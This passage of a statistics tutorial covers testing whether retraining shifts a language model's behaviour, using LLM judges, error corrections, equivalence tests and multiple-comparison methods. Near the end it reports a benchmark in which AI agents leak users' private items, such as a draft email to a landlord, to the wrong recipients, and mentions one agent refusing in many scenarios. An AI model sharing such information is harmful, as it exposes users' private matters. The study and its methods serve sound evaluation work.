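If the flags in the running example came from the judge above, the corrected rates would be (0.10 − 0.05)/0.85 = 5.9% before retraining and (0.14 − 0.05)/0.85 = 10.6% after. The difference would be 4.7 points, with an interval of −1.4 to +10.8. The p-value would still be 0.13, because the correction divides the difference and its standard error by the same number. The correction removes the bias in the estimate but doesn't recover the lost power.

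This calculation treats sensitivity and specificity as known. In practice, testers estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of answers with verdicts from both people and the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction in this way and proposes a method for allocating the calibration labels so that the interval is as short as possible. If the calibration set contains *m*₁ true "yes" and *m*₀ true "no" answers and is separate from the *n* answers in the arm, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

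SE = √( q(1 − q)/n + θ²Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The second and third terms are the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. In an example with a true rate of 10%, 300 judged answers and 100 calibration answers, about 10 of which are truly "yes", these terms more than double the variance. The standard error is 3.5 points, but would be 2.3 if the judge's error rates were known. An interval that ignored the uncertainty in those error rates would be a third too narrow. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from specificity, because 90% of the answers are truly "no" and the judge can mistake any of them for "yes".

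*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is small. If the denominator is 0.2, for instance, any error in the numerator is multiplied by five.

The same paper points out that testers can reuse one calibration set for several models only if the judge errs equally often on each. In that case, the false-positive term cancels from the difference and the calibration adds little uncertainty. When the error rates differ, as with the warmer answers, correcting with a shared set enlarges the false shift from 3.6 points to 4.2, so each arm needs its own calibration set.

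### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the judge's net error directly. Suppose the judge flags 17% of 300 answers. On 100 other randomly chosen answers from the same arm, the judge flags 18 and people flag 14, so the judge overcounts by 4 percentage points. The corrected rate is 13%.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight λ between 0 and 1:

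estimate = human rate on the 100 + λ × (judge's rate on the 300 − judge's rate on the 100)

The estimate is the 13% above when λ = 1 and the human rate of 14% when λ = 0. The method sets λ to minimise the variance, so a poor judge has little influence. The interval includes the uncertainty from the human-labelled sample. Each arm has its own human labels, so the method doesn't require the judge's errors to be equal across arms.

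For the judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a true rate of 10% and 100 human labels, the approximate standard errors are:

| Method | 300 judged answers | 10,000 judged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's error rates known exactly | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Human labels alone | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates estimated | 3.5 points | 2.7 points |

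With 300 judged answers, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than using the human labels alone. It uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, while prediction-powered inference also uses them as direct evidence about the rate being measured. But with 300 judged answers and 100 human labels in each arm, prediction-powered inference still has a standard error of 3.4 points for the difference, which is too large to detect a 4-point change reliably.

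Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, studied a related problem, how to certify that a model's failure rate is below a fixed limit. Their test has three steps:

1. Estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate from a small human-labelled set.
2. Convert the limit on the true rate into a limit on the judge's observed rate.
3. Lower that limit by a margin that includes the uncertainty from both datasets, and certify the model if its observed rate is below the result.

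With the judge above, a model with a true failure rate at the 10% limit would have an expected observed rate of 13.5%. For 100 human labels, 10,000 judged answers and a 5% risk of certifying a model at the limit, the margin lowers the observed rate needed to pass to about 9.7%. A model would then need a true failure rate of about 5.5% to have an even chance of passing. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, a true failure rate of 9.3% would be enough. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from estimating these error rates the "Oracle Gap".

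Feng and colleagues ran the test on simulated data, on two collections of toxic or hateful comments, and on a small language model's answers to safety prompts. The rate of false certifications stayed near the intended 5%. When the judge was good, the test was more powerful than using human labels alone, but prediction-powered inference was usually more powerful than both, and no practical method closed the gap. Feng and colleagues defend their test because it shows how the judge errs, which helps testers choose a better judge. They claim a guarantee for finite samples, but their theorem allows an extra error that vanishes only as the datasets grow. With 100 labels and a 10% failure rate, the judge's sensitivity is estimated from only about ten answers.

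Their condition for when a judge is worth using can be hard to meet. To certify that a model with a true rate of 5% is below a limit of 10%, a judge with 90% sensitivity needs about 98% specificity to improve on the human labels alone, no matter how many answers it judges.

Arawjo's software package, evalstats, applies prediction-powered inference to nine standard significance tests. Arawjo checked each test in 2,046 simulated scenarios with no true difference, varying the judge's bias and noise, the sample size and the number of human labels. The corrected tests kept false positives near 5%, while tests on the raw judge scores often did not. For yes-or-no verdicts, Arawjo validated only two versions of the t-test. In the essay example, the corrected p-value was 0.31. Arawjo repeated that analysis with 300 random choices of which essays had human scores, and the corrected test found a difference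 5.0% of the time.

The gain in precision depends on the squared correlation ρ² between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. If people label *h* of the *N* judged answers, the data are worth about

h / [1 − ρ²(1 − h/N)]

human labels. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. At 0.4, adding 300 judge scores to 30 human labels is worth only about 17 more human labels. The judge in the table has a ρ² of 0.56 at a true rate of 10%.

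To measure the judge's errors, people need to label a random sample of answers. If testers also use those answers to adjust the judge's instructions, they will underestimate its errors. In a paired design, people should label both answers to each selected prompt. Arawjo suggests at least 30 human labels per arm, but if 10% of answers show the behaviour, 30 labels will include only about three true cases, so a behavioural probe needs more.

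### Disagreement between judges

A different judge might have reacted less to the warmer answers, or not at all. Anand treats this as a source of variance, using about 350,000 scores that nine judges gave on a scale from 0 to 5. Each score is a sum of effects for the system under test, the question, the judge and their combinations. When two systems answer the same questions and have the same judges, the question and judge effects cancel from the difference. With *I* questions, *J* judges and one run, the variance of the difference is

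2 × [ σ²(system × question)/I + σ²(system × judge)/J + σ²(remainder)/(I × J) ]

The middle term represents a judge's tendency to favour one system over another, beyond any general harshness. It doesn't contain *I*, so only adding judges can reduce it, not adding questions.

Anand expresses the consequence as a ceiling on reliability, the share of the variance in systems' scores that reflects real differences between them. With unlimited questions on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, reliability could reach at most 0.60 with one judge from the full panel of nine, and 0.80 with one from the six current judges. When judges chose the better of two answers, the ceiling rose to 0.99. Anand concludes that the problem comes from scoring on a scale rather than from model judges in general.

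That conclusion is too optimistic for small shifts. The ceiling was high partly because the systems were so different, with win rates from 10% to 87%. The system-by-judge variance was still 0.0011, so by Anand's formula the smallest detectable difference with one judge and unlimited questions is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011), or about 9 percentage points. The estimate is rough because it comes from 11 systems and four judges, but variance that hardly affects the ranking of very different systems can hide a 4-point change between two versions of one model.

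Anand didn't test yes-or-no verdicts on single answers, but the formula for the observed rate shows when the term matters for them. Suppose each judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both arms, and Se + Sp − 1 is 0.80 for one judge and 0.90 for the other. If the true rate rises by 4 points, the first judge measures a rise of 3.2 points and the second a rise of 3.6. The term is negligible here because the measured rises differ by only 0.4 points, and they wouldn't differ at all if the true rate hadn't changed.

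The number of judges matters when their error rates change between arms by different amounts. If the resulting false shift varies from judge to judge with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a probe with one judge can't reliably detect an observed change smaller than 2.8 × 1.5 = 4.2 points, however many answers it contains. Four judges with independent errors would halve that limit.

Whether the term is needed also depends on what the tester wants to claim. To claim that the model has become more sycophantic, the tester needs to allow for other judges. That allowance is unnecessary if the claim is only that one particular judge now flags more answers, just as a claim about a fixed set of prompts needs no allowance for other prompts.

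Adding judges averages out only the errors on which they differ. In Anand's data, judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as those from the same family, so judges on a mixed panel are more independent. But on the public question sets, answer length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems, which suggests that many judges share a preference about length. Arawjo's essay scores were an average over six models from six providers, and the false difference remained until human labels corrected it.

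## Reading null results, selected results and many comparisons

Even with a perfect judge, testers can misread a correct test result. In the running example, the p-value is 0.13 and the 95% interval includes a rise of 9 points, so the result does not show that retraining left the model unchanged.

This mistake is common. For *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) searched one psychology journal for "no effect" and found 108 articles, nearly all of which had concluded that there was no effect because a result was non-significant.

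### Equivalence testing

No sample can show that a difference is exactly zero, but a large enough one can show that it is small. The tester first chooses a margin *m*, the smallest change that would matter. The usual method, called two one-sided tests or TOST, then has three steps:

1. Test the null hypothesis that the true rate fell by *m* or more.
2. Test the null hypothesis that it rose by *m* or more.
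3. If both tests reject at the 5% level, conclude that the true change lies between −*m* and +*m*.

A one-sided test at the 5% level uses 1.645 standard errors, so both tests reject exactly when the 90% interval for the difference lies inside the margin. The tester doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because the true difference can't be beyond both ends of the margin at once.

Lakens points out that an ordinary test and an equivalence test together have four possible outcomes. These examples use a margin of 3 points and Wald intervals:

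| Flags before and after | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significant change? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 42 of 300 | −1.2 to +9.2 | −0.4 to +8.4 | no | no |
| 30 and 54 of 300 | +2.5 to +13.5 | +3.4 to +12.6 | yes | no |
| 200 and 210 of 2,000 | −1.4 to +2.4 | −1.1 to +2.1 | no | yes |
| 500 and 575 of 5,000 | +0.3 to +2.7 | +0.5 to +2.5 | yes | yes |

The running example is in the first row, where the data settle nothing.

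With 300 judgments per arm and a rate near 10%, equivalence within 3 points is out of reach. Even if both arms have exactly 30 flags, the standard error of the difference is 2.45 points and the 90% interval is −4.0 to +4.0. The interval fits inside the margin only from about 540 judgments per arm, and then only if the observed rates are almost identical. For a given power, the required number per arm is

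n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.28)² / m²

The 1.28 replaces the 0.84 of the ordinary power formula because both tests have to succeed. A failure rate of 20% is split into 10% for each test, and 90% of a normal curve lies below 1.28. For a rate of 10% and a margin of 3 points, the formula gives about 1,713 judgments per arm. Lakens's table lists the same number for a margin of 0.1 standard deviations, which is 3 points here because one judgment has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3.

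That number applies only if the true change is zero. If the true rate rose by 1 point, it is only 2 points from the margin, and the probe needs about 2,900 judgments per arm. Testers who care only about a rise, for example because a release rule forbids making the model more sycophantic, can drop the test for a fall. They then need about 1,240 judgments per arm if nothing changed. Pairing also reduces the sample needed, to about 890 prompts with the 9.3% discordant share from the earlier paired example.

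### Where the margin comes from

A tester who sets the margin after seeing the data can always declare equivalence by choosing one slightly wider than the interval. Testers therefore have to set the margin before seeing the data and give a reason for it.

*NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used an equivalence margin of 10 points because its difficulty levels have the same tolerance. All 12 models tested were equivalent in the two languages by this margin, although McNemar's test found significant gaps of up to 4.8 points for four of them. The margin may suit puzzles, but it would be useless for a behaviour with a 10% base rate, since a rise to 19% would count as no change. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 points for comparisons within one tier of models because the gap between tiers was 30 to 48 points. Five points is small relative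 to that gap, but a user may still notice it. For a behavioural probe, it is better to base the margin on the consequences of a change. A 3-point rise in sycophancy means 30 more sycophantic answers per thousand, and the testers have to decide whether they would release the model anyway.

Lakens suggests that researchers who have no such reason should set the margin at the smallest effect their study has enough power to examine. This is poor advice for probes, because it sets the easiest standard for the smallest study. With 300 judgments per arm and a rate of 10%, the margin would be about 7.2 percentage points.

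A report can instead give the tightest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. In the running example, "We can rule out a rise of more than 8.4 points" is more useful than "no significant change". *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also reports the tightest margin but warns that it only excludes larger effects and doesn't establish equivalence. One of its replications, with 33 observations, could exclude only effects of 0.43 standard deviations or more, and the paper calls that result inconclusive.

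Published claims of equivalence rarely meet these standards. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model (one stored with fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run) performs as well as the original. None of the claims had a margin set in advance, and five came with too little information for a reader to assess them numerically.

Singh also shows why nearly equal scores are weak evidence that two models are equivalent. Across 1,707 comparisons from public records, 145 pairs of models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those pairs the two models got different questions right. In one experiment, two compressed versions of a model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, but 17.7% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points with 80% power would take 2,730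 problems. However, the calculation uses a normal quantile of 0.84 instead of 1.28, so 2,730 problems would give only about 60% power, and about 3,780 are needed for 80%.

### Two papers that audit their own null results

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested whether a judge model changes its verdict when the instructions are reworded. They gave 25 judges four tasks and compared each judge's agreement across two wordings with its agreement across two identical runs. The effect of rewording is the drop in agreement from the identical runs to the reworded ones. The preference task, in which the judge picks the better of two responses, had 130 items and usable results from 20 judges.

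They also calculated the minimum detectable effect for each judge and task, as 2.8 times the standard error. It was larger than the measured effect in 13 of the 20 preference results, and in 36 of the 87 results across all four tasks. They call these 36 results uninformative rather than null.

That label is slightly too harsh. An effect smaller than 2.8 standard errors can still be significant, and in four of the 13 preference results the 95% interval excludes zero. For example, rewording lowered agreement by 2.7 points for the judge listed as gemini-flash, with an interval of 0.4 to 5.8. The warning is right for the other nine, which are null results. An earlier version of the benchmark shows how a null result can mislead. It tested three judges from one company and reported no meaningful effect on judgments of factual accuracy. With 24 judges, the average drop on that task was 5.7 points.

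Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026), in *Memory Canonicalization*, took notes that a chatbot stores about its user and rewrote the ambiguous ones to be explicit. They then measured whether three models gave more consistent answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 172 notes, rewriting raised factual consistency by only 0.009 (p = 0.46). They estimated that the study could reliably detect an improvement of 0.033, and that detecting an effect as small as the observed one would take 10 to 15 times as many notes.

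They conclude that the result fits a small effect about as well as no effect. This is correct, but the study was more informative than they suggest. The 95% interval of −0.014 to +0.033 rules out large improvements, and the implied 90% interval ends at about 0.029. They could have reported equivalence if they had declared in advance that an improvement below 0.03 would not justify the rewriting. The power calculation can't replace setting that threshold, and the factor of 10 to 15 depends on an observed effect that is mostly noise.

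### Why significant shifts are too large

Suppose retraining raises the rate from 10% to 14%, and many laboratories each test this with 300 judgments per arm. Their estimates will scatter around the true rise of 4 points with a standard error of 2.65 points. A rise is significant only if it exceeds about 5.2 points, so every laboratory that finds a significant rise overestimates the true one. If only those laboratories publish, the published estimates will average about 6.9 points, 1.7 times the true rise.

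Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define two errors for this situation. A Type M (magnitude) error is an overestimate of the effect's size, and they measure it by the exaggeration ratio, the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. A Type S (sign) error is a significant estimate in the wrong direction. Both depend only on the true effect and the standard error. For 300 independent judgments per arm and a base rate of 10%, the normal approximation gives:

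| True rise | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7% | 13% | 5.9 |
| 2 points | 12% | 2.5% | 3.1 |
| 4 points | 33% | 0.1% | 1.7 |
| 8 points | 81% | almost none | 1.1 |

When a shift is large enough for 300 judgments to detect reliably, significant results are not seriously wrong about its size or direction. When the true shift is a rise of 1 point, a significant result is a misleading estimate of it, and about one in seven or eight significant results would show a fall.

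The effect size assumed in a power calculation has to come from outside the study. Gelman and Carlin illustrate this with a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 8 percentage points more often than other parents did (p = 0.015). Other research on sex ratios suggests that any real difference is well below 1 point. They calculate a standard error of 3.3 points from the p-value. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a significant result would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time and would exaggerate the difference 25-fold on average. A power calculation that used the study's own estimate of 8 points would miss this problem and make the study look adequate.

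People who test language models can often find outside evidence in their own records. If each of the last ten rounds of retraining moved the sycophancy rate by 1 or 2 points, a statistically significant rise of 7 points in the latest round is probably an overestimate, unless that round was unusual.

Statisticians disagree about how often to use these calculations. In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, Lakens and his co-authors recommend alternatives. One is the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that would be significant. Another, in place of a Type S calculation, is a test of whether the effect exceeds a stated minimum. Lakens (2025) goes further in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, calling Type S errors conceptually incoherent. Gelman replied under the same post that he still recommends both calculations for regular use, although he seldom needs them because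 he rarely selects results by significance.

For a probe, the critical effect size is easier to publish than the exaggeration ratio because it doesn't require a guess about the true effect. With 30 flags in the first arm, it is 5.3 points, so any significant rise had to be at least that large. It doesn't show how much a particular result is likely to exaggerate the true effect. The exaggeration ratio estimates this, and is useful when testers have good outside evidence about typical shifts.

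### Many probes at once

Laboratories rarely test only one behaviour. If a laboratory runs 20 independent probes on a retrained model and nothing has changed, each test has a 95% chance of avoiding a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 300 judgments per arm and rates near 10%, the largest of the 20 observed shifts will typically be about 5 points, which is more than the shift in the running example.

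Three corrections are in common use. They differ in how they set the p-value thresholds. Suppose six probes give the p-values below, sorted from smallest to largest:

| P-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
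| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.300 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, five of the six are significant.

- Bonferroni divides 0.05 by the number of tests and applies the result to all of them. Only 0.004 passes.
- Holm divides 0.05 by 6 for the smallest p-value, by 5 for the next, and so on, and stops at the first failure. The p-values 0.004, 0.009 and 0.012 pass, and 0.030 fails.
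- Benjamini–Hochberg multiplies 0.05 by the rank and divides by 6. It finds the largest p-value that is below its own threshold, here 0.030, and accepts that one and all smaller ones, so four pass.

Bonferroni and Holm both keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Holm never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni, so Bonferroni's only advantage is simplicity. Benjamini–Hochberg is less strict and ensures that, on average, at most 5% of the shifts declared significant are false. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) uses Holm for its six main tests and Benjamini–Hochberg only to check whether its conclusions depend on the stricter method. Bellibatlu and colleagues similarly apply Holm to one overall test per task and Benjamini–Hochberg, with a limit of 10%, to the individual judges. At that limit, 68 of their 87 results are significant,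 and up to about seven of those would be expected to be false.

This division is sensible for probes too. A laboratory screening 20 behaviours to choose which to study further can tolerate some false leads. If it plans to announce that retraining made the model more sycophantic, it should use the Holm correction.

A correction for multiple comparisons must cover every test the laboratory ran, including those it doesn't report. *evalci* compares nine models on a test of general knowledge and highlights the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, but it applies the Holm correction to all 36 possible pairs. After this correction, three of the eight gaps are not significant.

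Vadnere and Lonarkar ran six tests. Their best result was an improvement of 0.050 in how consistently the models handled emotional content, with a p-value of 0.010. That is above 0.0083 (0.05/6), and the other five p-values are all above 0.10, so none of the six results is significant under any of the three corrections. Published alone, the best result would have looked significant at the 0.05 level, but they reported all six tests and called the finding exploratory.

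Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces power. A Bonferroni correction over 20 probes lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors. If the standard error stays the same, the minimum detectable effect becomes (3.02 + 0.84)/(1.96 + 0.84) = 1.38 times as large. With a base rate of 10% and 300 judgments per arm, it grows slightly more, from 7.9 points to about 11.5, because the standard error increases as the rate rises towards 50%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 14% takes about 1,970 judgments per arm instead of 1,035. Arcuschin and colleagues, who used Bonferroni thresholds in their search for hidden biases, could accept the loss of power because they had hundreds or thousands of pairs for each effect.

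### Looking at the data as they arrive

A tester might run 100 judgments per arm, find nothing significant, and add another 100, then another. Each look at the data adds another chance of a false positive. If the tester stops at the first p-value below 0.05, three equally spaced looks raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 11%, and five raise it to about 14%. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), 100 looks produced false positives in 37.6% of studies. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that with no limit on the number of looks, the probability of a false positive tends to one.

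Vadnere and Lonarkar checked running averages at 14, 19, 33, 43 and 108 notes. At the smaller sizes, the effect on factual consistency seemed the larger and steadier one, but it had disappeared by the end. These early checks did not harm their final test because they continued to the planned size, but if they had stopped early, they might have published the wrong effect.

If testers want to stop early, they can plan their looks at the data in advance and use stricter thresholds. Stuart Pocock's 1977 rule uses the same threshold at every look, a p-value of 0.022 if there are three. For 80% power, this raises the maximum sample by about 17%, from 1,035 judgments per arm to about 1,210. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 rule requires very strong evidence at the first look and relaxes to nearly the usual threshold by the last. It adds less than 2% to the maximum sample but rarely allows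 stopping at the first look. Under either rule, a large shift can end the probe early and save judgments.

Anytime-valid methods allow any number of unplanned looks at the data. One kind works like a bet against the null hypothesis. In a paired probe, a tester starts with 1 unit of money and stakes 40% of the current total on "yes" at every discordant pair. The total is multiplied by 1.4 after a win and by 0.6 after a loss. If the null hypothesis is true, each discordant pair is like a fair coin toss, as in McNemar's test, and the chance of the total ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester may therefore stop and announce a rise as soon as the total reaches 20. *CELEUS* (2026) uses a rule of this type to evaluate language models. The equivalent for intervals is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% probability that every one of them contains the true value. *Efficient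 Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) constructs one for test scores.

Anytime-valid tests need stronger evidence than fixed-sample tests, as the paired version of the running example shows. It had 20 changes to "yes" and 8 to "no", and McNemar's exact test gave a p-value of 0.036. The bet ends at 1.4²⁰ × 0.6⁸, or about 14 units, short of the required 20. In Kotawala's audit of rankings, an anytime-valid test roughly doubled the significance threshold and left one more of the nine MMLU-Pro gaps unresolved. Such a strict test is hard to justify for a probe of 300, where a tester could plan two or three looks instead. It makes more sense for a leaderboard or a monitoring system that adds data indefinitely.

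Some Bayesians see no problem here, because the posterior distribution depends only on the data and the prior. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that Bayesian conclusions therefore stay valid whatever rule ended the collection. The posterior does keep its meaning, but that doesn't limit false alarms. With flat priors and 300 judgments, the posterior probability that the rate rose is almost exactly one minus the one-sided p-value. A tester who stops as soon as this probability exceeds 97.5% or falls below 2.5% will therefore raise false alarms about as often as one who watches p-values in the same way. The paper's preferred rule, stopping when the interval is narrow enough, is much safer because the interval's width hardly depends on whether the rate seems to have gone up or down.

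### Confirming a result with a fresh sample

A laboratory that picks the most interesting shift from 20 behaviours can test it again on new data. The new test covers only one behaviour, so it needs no correction for the other 19. Its estimate also isn't inflated by the search, provided the laboratory publishes the result whatever the outcome.

Suppose the laboratory repeats every probe with a p-value below 0.05 and announces a shift only if the repeat is significant in the same direction. A behaviour that hasn't changed has a 5% chance of passing the first test and a 2.5% chance of passing the repeat. Over 20 independent probes, the chance of any false announcement is about 2.5%. The weakness of this procedure is that the first test, with 300 judgments per arm, misses a true 4-point rise two times in three, and the probes it misses are not repeated.

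The repeat also has to be large enough. If the true rise is 4 points and the laboratory plans for 6.9 points, the average rise among significant first results, it will collect about 380 judgments per arm instead of 1,035 and have only 40% power. A failed repeat would then be only weak evidence that the shift was not real.

The new sample needs new prompts as well as new answers, because rerunning the first 300 can't show that the shift extends to other prompts. Vadnere and Lonarkar call for repeating their own study with a larger sample, independent judges and a preregistered plan, which they would publish before collecting the data. For a probe, that plan should name the behaviour, the prompts, the judge, the test, the number of judgments and the equivalence margin, so that a null result can also count as a finding.

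## When an effect is large enough that a formal test adds little

If the judge flags 15 of 300 answers before retraining and 90 of 300 after, the difference is clearly too large to be luck, even without a p-value. Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963), in *Bayesian statistical inference for psychological research*, call this the "interocular traumatic test", which the data pass when the conclusion hits the reader between the eyes. They credit the name to Joseph Berkson, whose criticism of Fisher's exact test was covered in an earlier section.

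"Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research" (Edwards, Lindman and Savage, 1963) argues for Bayesian statistics, which can lead to very different conclusions from a significance test on the same data. It says that all schools of statistics accept the interocular test, which a result passes if it is obvious from looking at the data, and that good experiments often pass it. But it also warns that a result an enthusiast finds obvious may look like random error to a sceptic, and it recommends a little arithmetic to check.

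### How large is large enough

The *z* statistic is the gap between the two rates divided by its standard error. With 300 independent judgments per arm, the standard error is largest when both rates are near 50%, at about 4.1 percentage points. A gap of 16 points is therefore about four standard errors or more.

Suppose the number of flags rises from 126 to 174, or from 42% to 58%. Pearson's chi-square test gives a p-value of 0.00009, and Fisher's exact test gives about 0.00012. Newcombe's interval for the rise is 8 to 24 percentage points. The result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 400 tests, so any reasonable test would lead to the same conclusion.

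At lower base rates the standard error is smaller, and a smaller gap is enough:

| Flags in the first arm of 300 | Flags in the second arm for p < 0.05 (Pearson) | Flags in the second arm for four standard errors | Gap at four standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 5.3 points |
| 6 | 15 | 29 | 7.7 points |
| 30 | 46 | 66 | 12.0 points |
| 60 | 81 | 104 | 14.7 points |
| 150 | 174 | 199 | 16.3 points |

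Four standard errors is a convenient round number, not an established threshold. With 30 flags in the first arm, a formal test is most useful when the second arm has roughly 40 to 65 flags, because few people can tell by eye that a rise to 46 is significant but a rise to 45 is not.

The rise from 15 to 90 flags is far beyond the threshold. The pooled rate is 17.5%, the standard error is 3.1 points and the gap is 25 points, so *z* is 8.1. Pearson's p-value is about seven times Fisher's, but both are below 10⁻¹⁵, so the difference between the p-values has no practical meaning.

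All these figures assume independent judgments. In the earlier example of 30 prompts with 10 answers each, clustering almost doubles the standard error, so the 16-point gap would be only about two standard errors and the 25-point gap about four.

### Small samples

A gap can also be obvious with very few judgments. If the judge flags 2 of 10 answers before retraining and 9 of 10 after, the p-value is 0.005 with Fisher's exact test, 0.003 with the mid-p test and 0.002 with Pearson's test, so the rate probably rose whichever test is used.

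Ten judgments per arm can be enough to decide that a new version needs investigation, but they are too few to establish how much it changed. Newcombe's interval for the rise is 27 to 87 points, so the retraining may have affected about a quarter of answers or nearly all of them.

A gap in a small sample is also weaker evidence if the tester searched for it. If both arms have a true rate of 50%, a difference of 7 or more flags between two arms of 10 occurs about once in 390 comparisons. Across 20 such probes, the chance of at least one difference that large is about 5%. Fisher's p-value of 0.005 would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 20 probes.

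### A gap of 85 points

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested whether AI agents that operate a user's apps share information with the wrong people. Each of their 117 scenarios gives the agent a task, such as sending a colleague a status update, and includes items the recipient should not see. A run counts as a leak if the agent's output contains at least one of those items. In one scenario, the user wanted a colleague to know which files were open, to help with a bug, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also listed a draft email to the user's landlord about mould.

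Of the 15 agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 leaked least, in 16 of 117 scenarios (13.7%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked most, in 115 of 117 (98.3%). If the two agents' results are treated as independent samples, these rates differ by 13 standard errors.

Both agents faced the same scenarios, so McNemar's test is appropriate. It depends on the number of discordant pairs (scenarios where only one agent leaked), which the two leak rates almost determine here. Gemini avoided a leak in only two scenarios, so there are at most two where only Claude leaked. The split is therefore between 99 for Gemini and 0 for Claude, and 101 and 2, so McNemar's *z* is at least 9.7.

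The scenarios aren't independent, because software generated them from 28 hand-written seeds, with one to ten variants per seed. Even if all variants of a seed always gave the same result, the 117 scenarios would count as at least 14 independent ones, and the gap would still be more than four standard errors.

The first of Goel and Gurevych's two power tables gives the smallest difference that each part of the study can detect, which for the main study is 11.7 points at 80% power. This matches the formula for comparing one arm with a fixed value, although the paper describes a test of two proportions. Two independent arms of 117 could detect a rise of about 16 points from the 65% base rate that the paper's figures imply. A paired analysis could detect 11.7 points if about a fifth of the scenarios had different results for the two agents. The choice of calculation doesn't matter for a gap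 of 85 points, which is at least five times the minimum under any of them.

The second table reports a "retrospective power" of 1.000 for the same gap. This is the observed power discussed earlier, and it only restates a tiny p-value. The power tables therefore add almost nothing to the paper's main comparison.

A correct minimum detectable effect is more useful when two models' rates are closer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of scenarios, 5.1 points more than Claude Opus 4.7. An unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.29, so 117 scenarios aren't enough to show clearly which of the two leaks less.

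The retrospective power figures can mislead when the sample is small. In a second experiment, agents had to navigate the apps on screen instead of reading their contents as text. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the table lists a rise in leakage from 46% to 80%, with power of 0.999. That power is consistent with a sample of 50, but the agent got far enough to count in only 10 runs, and it leaked in 8 of them. The 46% also includes refusals, which the 80% leaves out. Without refusals, the earlier rate is 54 of 99 (54.5%), and Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.18 if the two sets of runs are independent. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rise from 14% to 43% (6 of 14 runs) has a p-value of about 0.015.

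Goel and Gurevych acknowledge these small denominators and call the second experiment suggestive, which reflects the strength of the evidence better than the power of 0.999 does.

### What a tiny p-value does not rule out

A small p-value makes chance an implausible explanation for a gap but doesn't rule out other explanations. GPT-5.4's leakage is nearly 80 points below Gemini's, which is too large a gap for chance to explain. Refusals explain part of it, since GPT-5.4 refused to act in 41.9% of scenarios. When it did act, its leakage rate was 32.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused only 1.7% of the time, so its low leakage rate mostly reflects what it shared when it acted.

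The size of the gap also doesn't show how often the agents would leak in ordinary use. The software that generated the scenarios tested them on three other models and kept the scenarios in which those models usually completed the task and leaked something serious. Goel and Gurevych therefore advise readers to use the rates to compare agents, not to estimate the risk in deployment.

Faulty data can produce an overwhelming result too. *I disagree with Alan Turing and Daniel Kahneman regarding the strength of statistical evidence* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, discusses J. B. Rhine's experiments of the 1930s and 1940s, which seemed to prove telepathy and clairvoyance. It took many years for others to uncover the errors and fabrications in them. More trials would not have helped, because the problem was in how the experimenters produced the data.

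The more likely faults in a behavioural probe are ordinary ones. The new arm may have run without its system prompt, software may have cut its answers short, or the judge may make more errors on one arm than on the other. If a rate jumps from 5% to 30% after minor retraining, it is worth reading some of the flagged answers before reporting the result.

### Three prompts out of ten

The most common trap is a large number of judgments from a small number of prompts. Suppose the 300 judgments in each arm come from 10 prompts, each sampled 30 times:

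| Prompts | Flags before, per prompt | Flags after, per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 prompts | 5 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 7 prompts | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Total | 15 of 300 | 90 of 300 |

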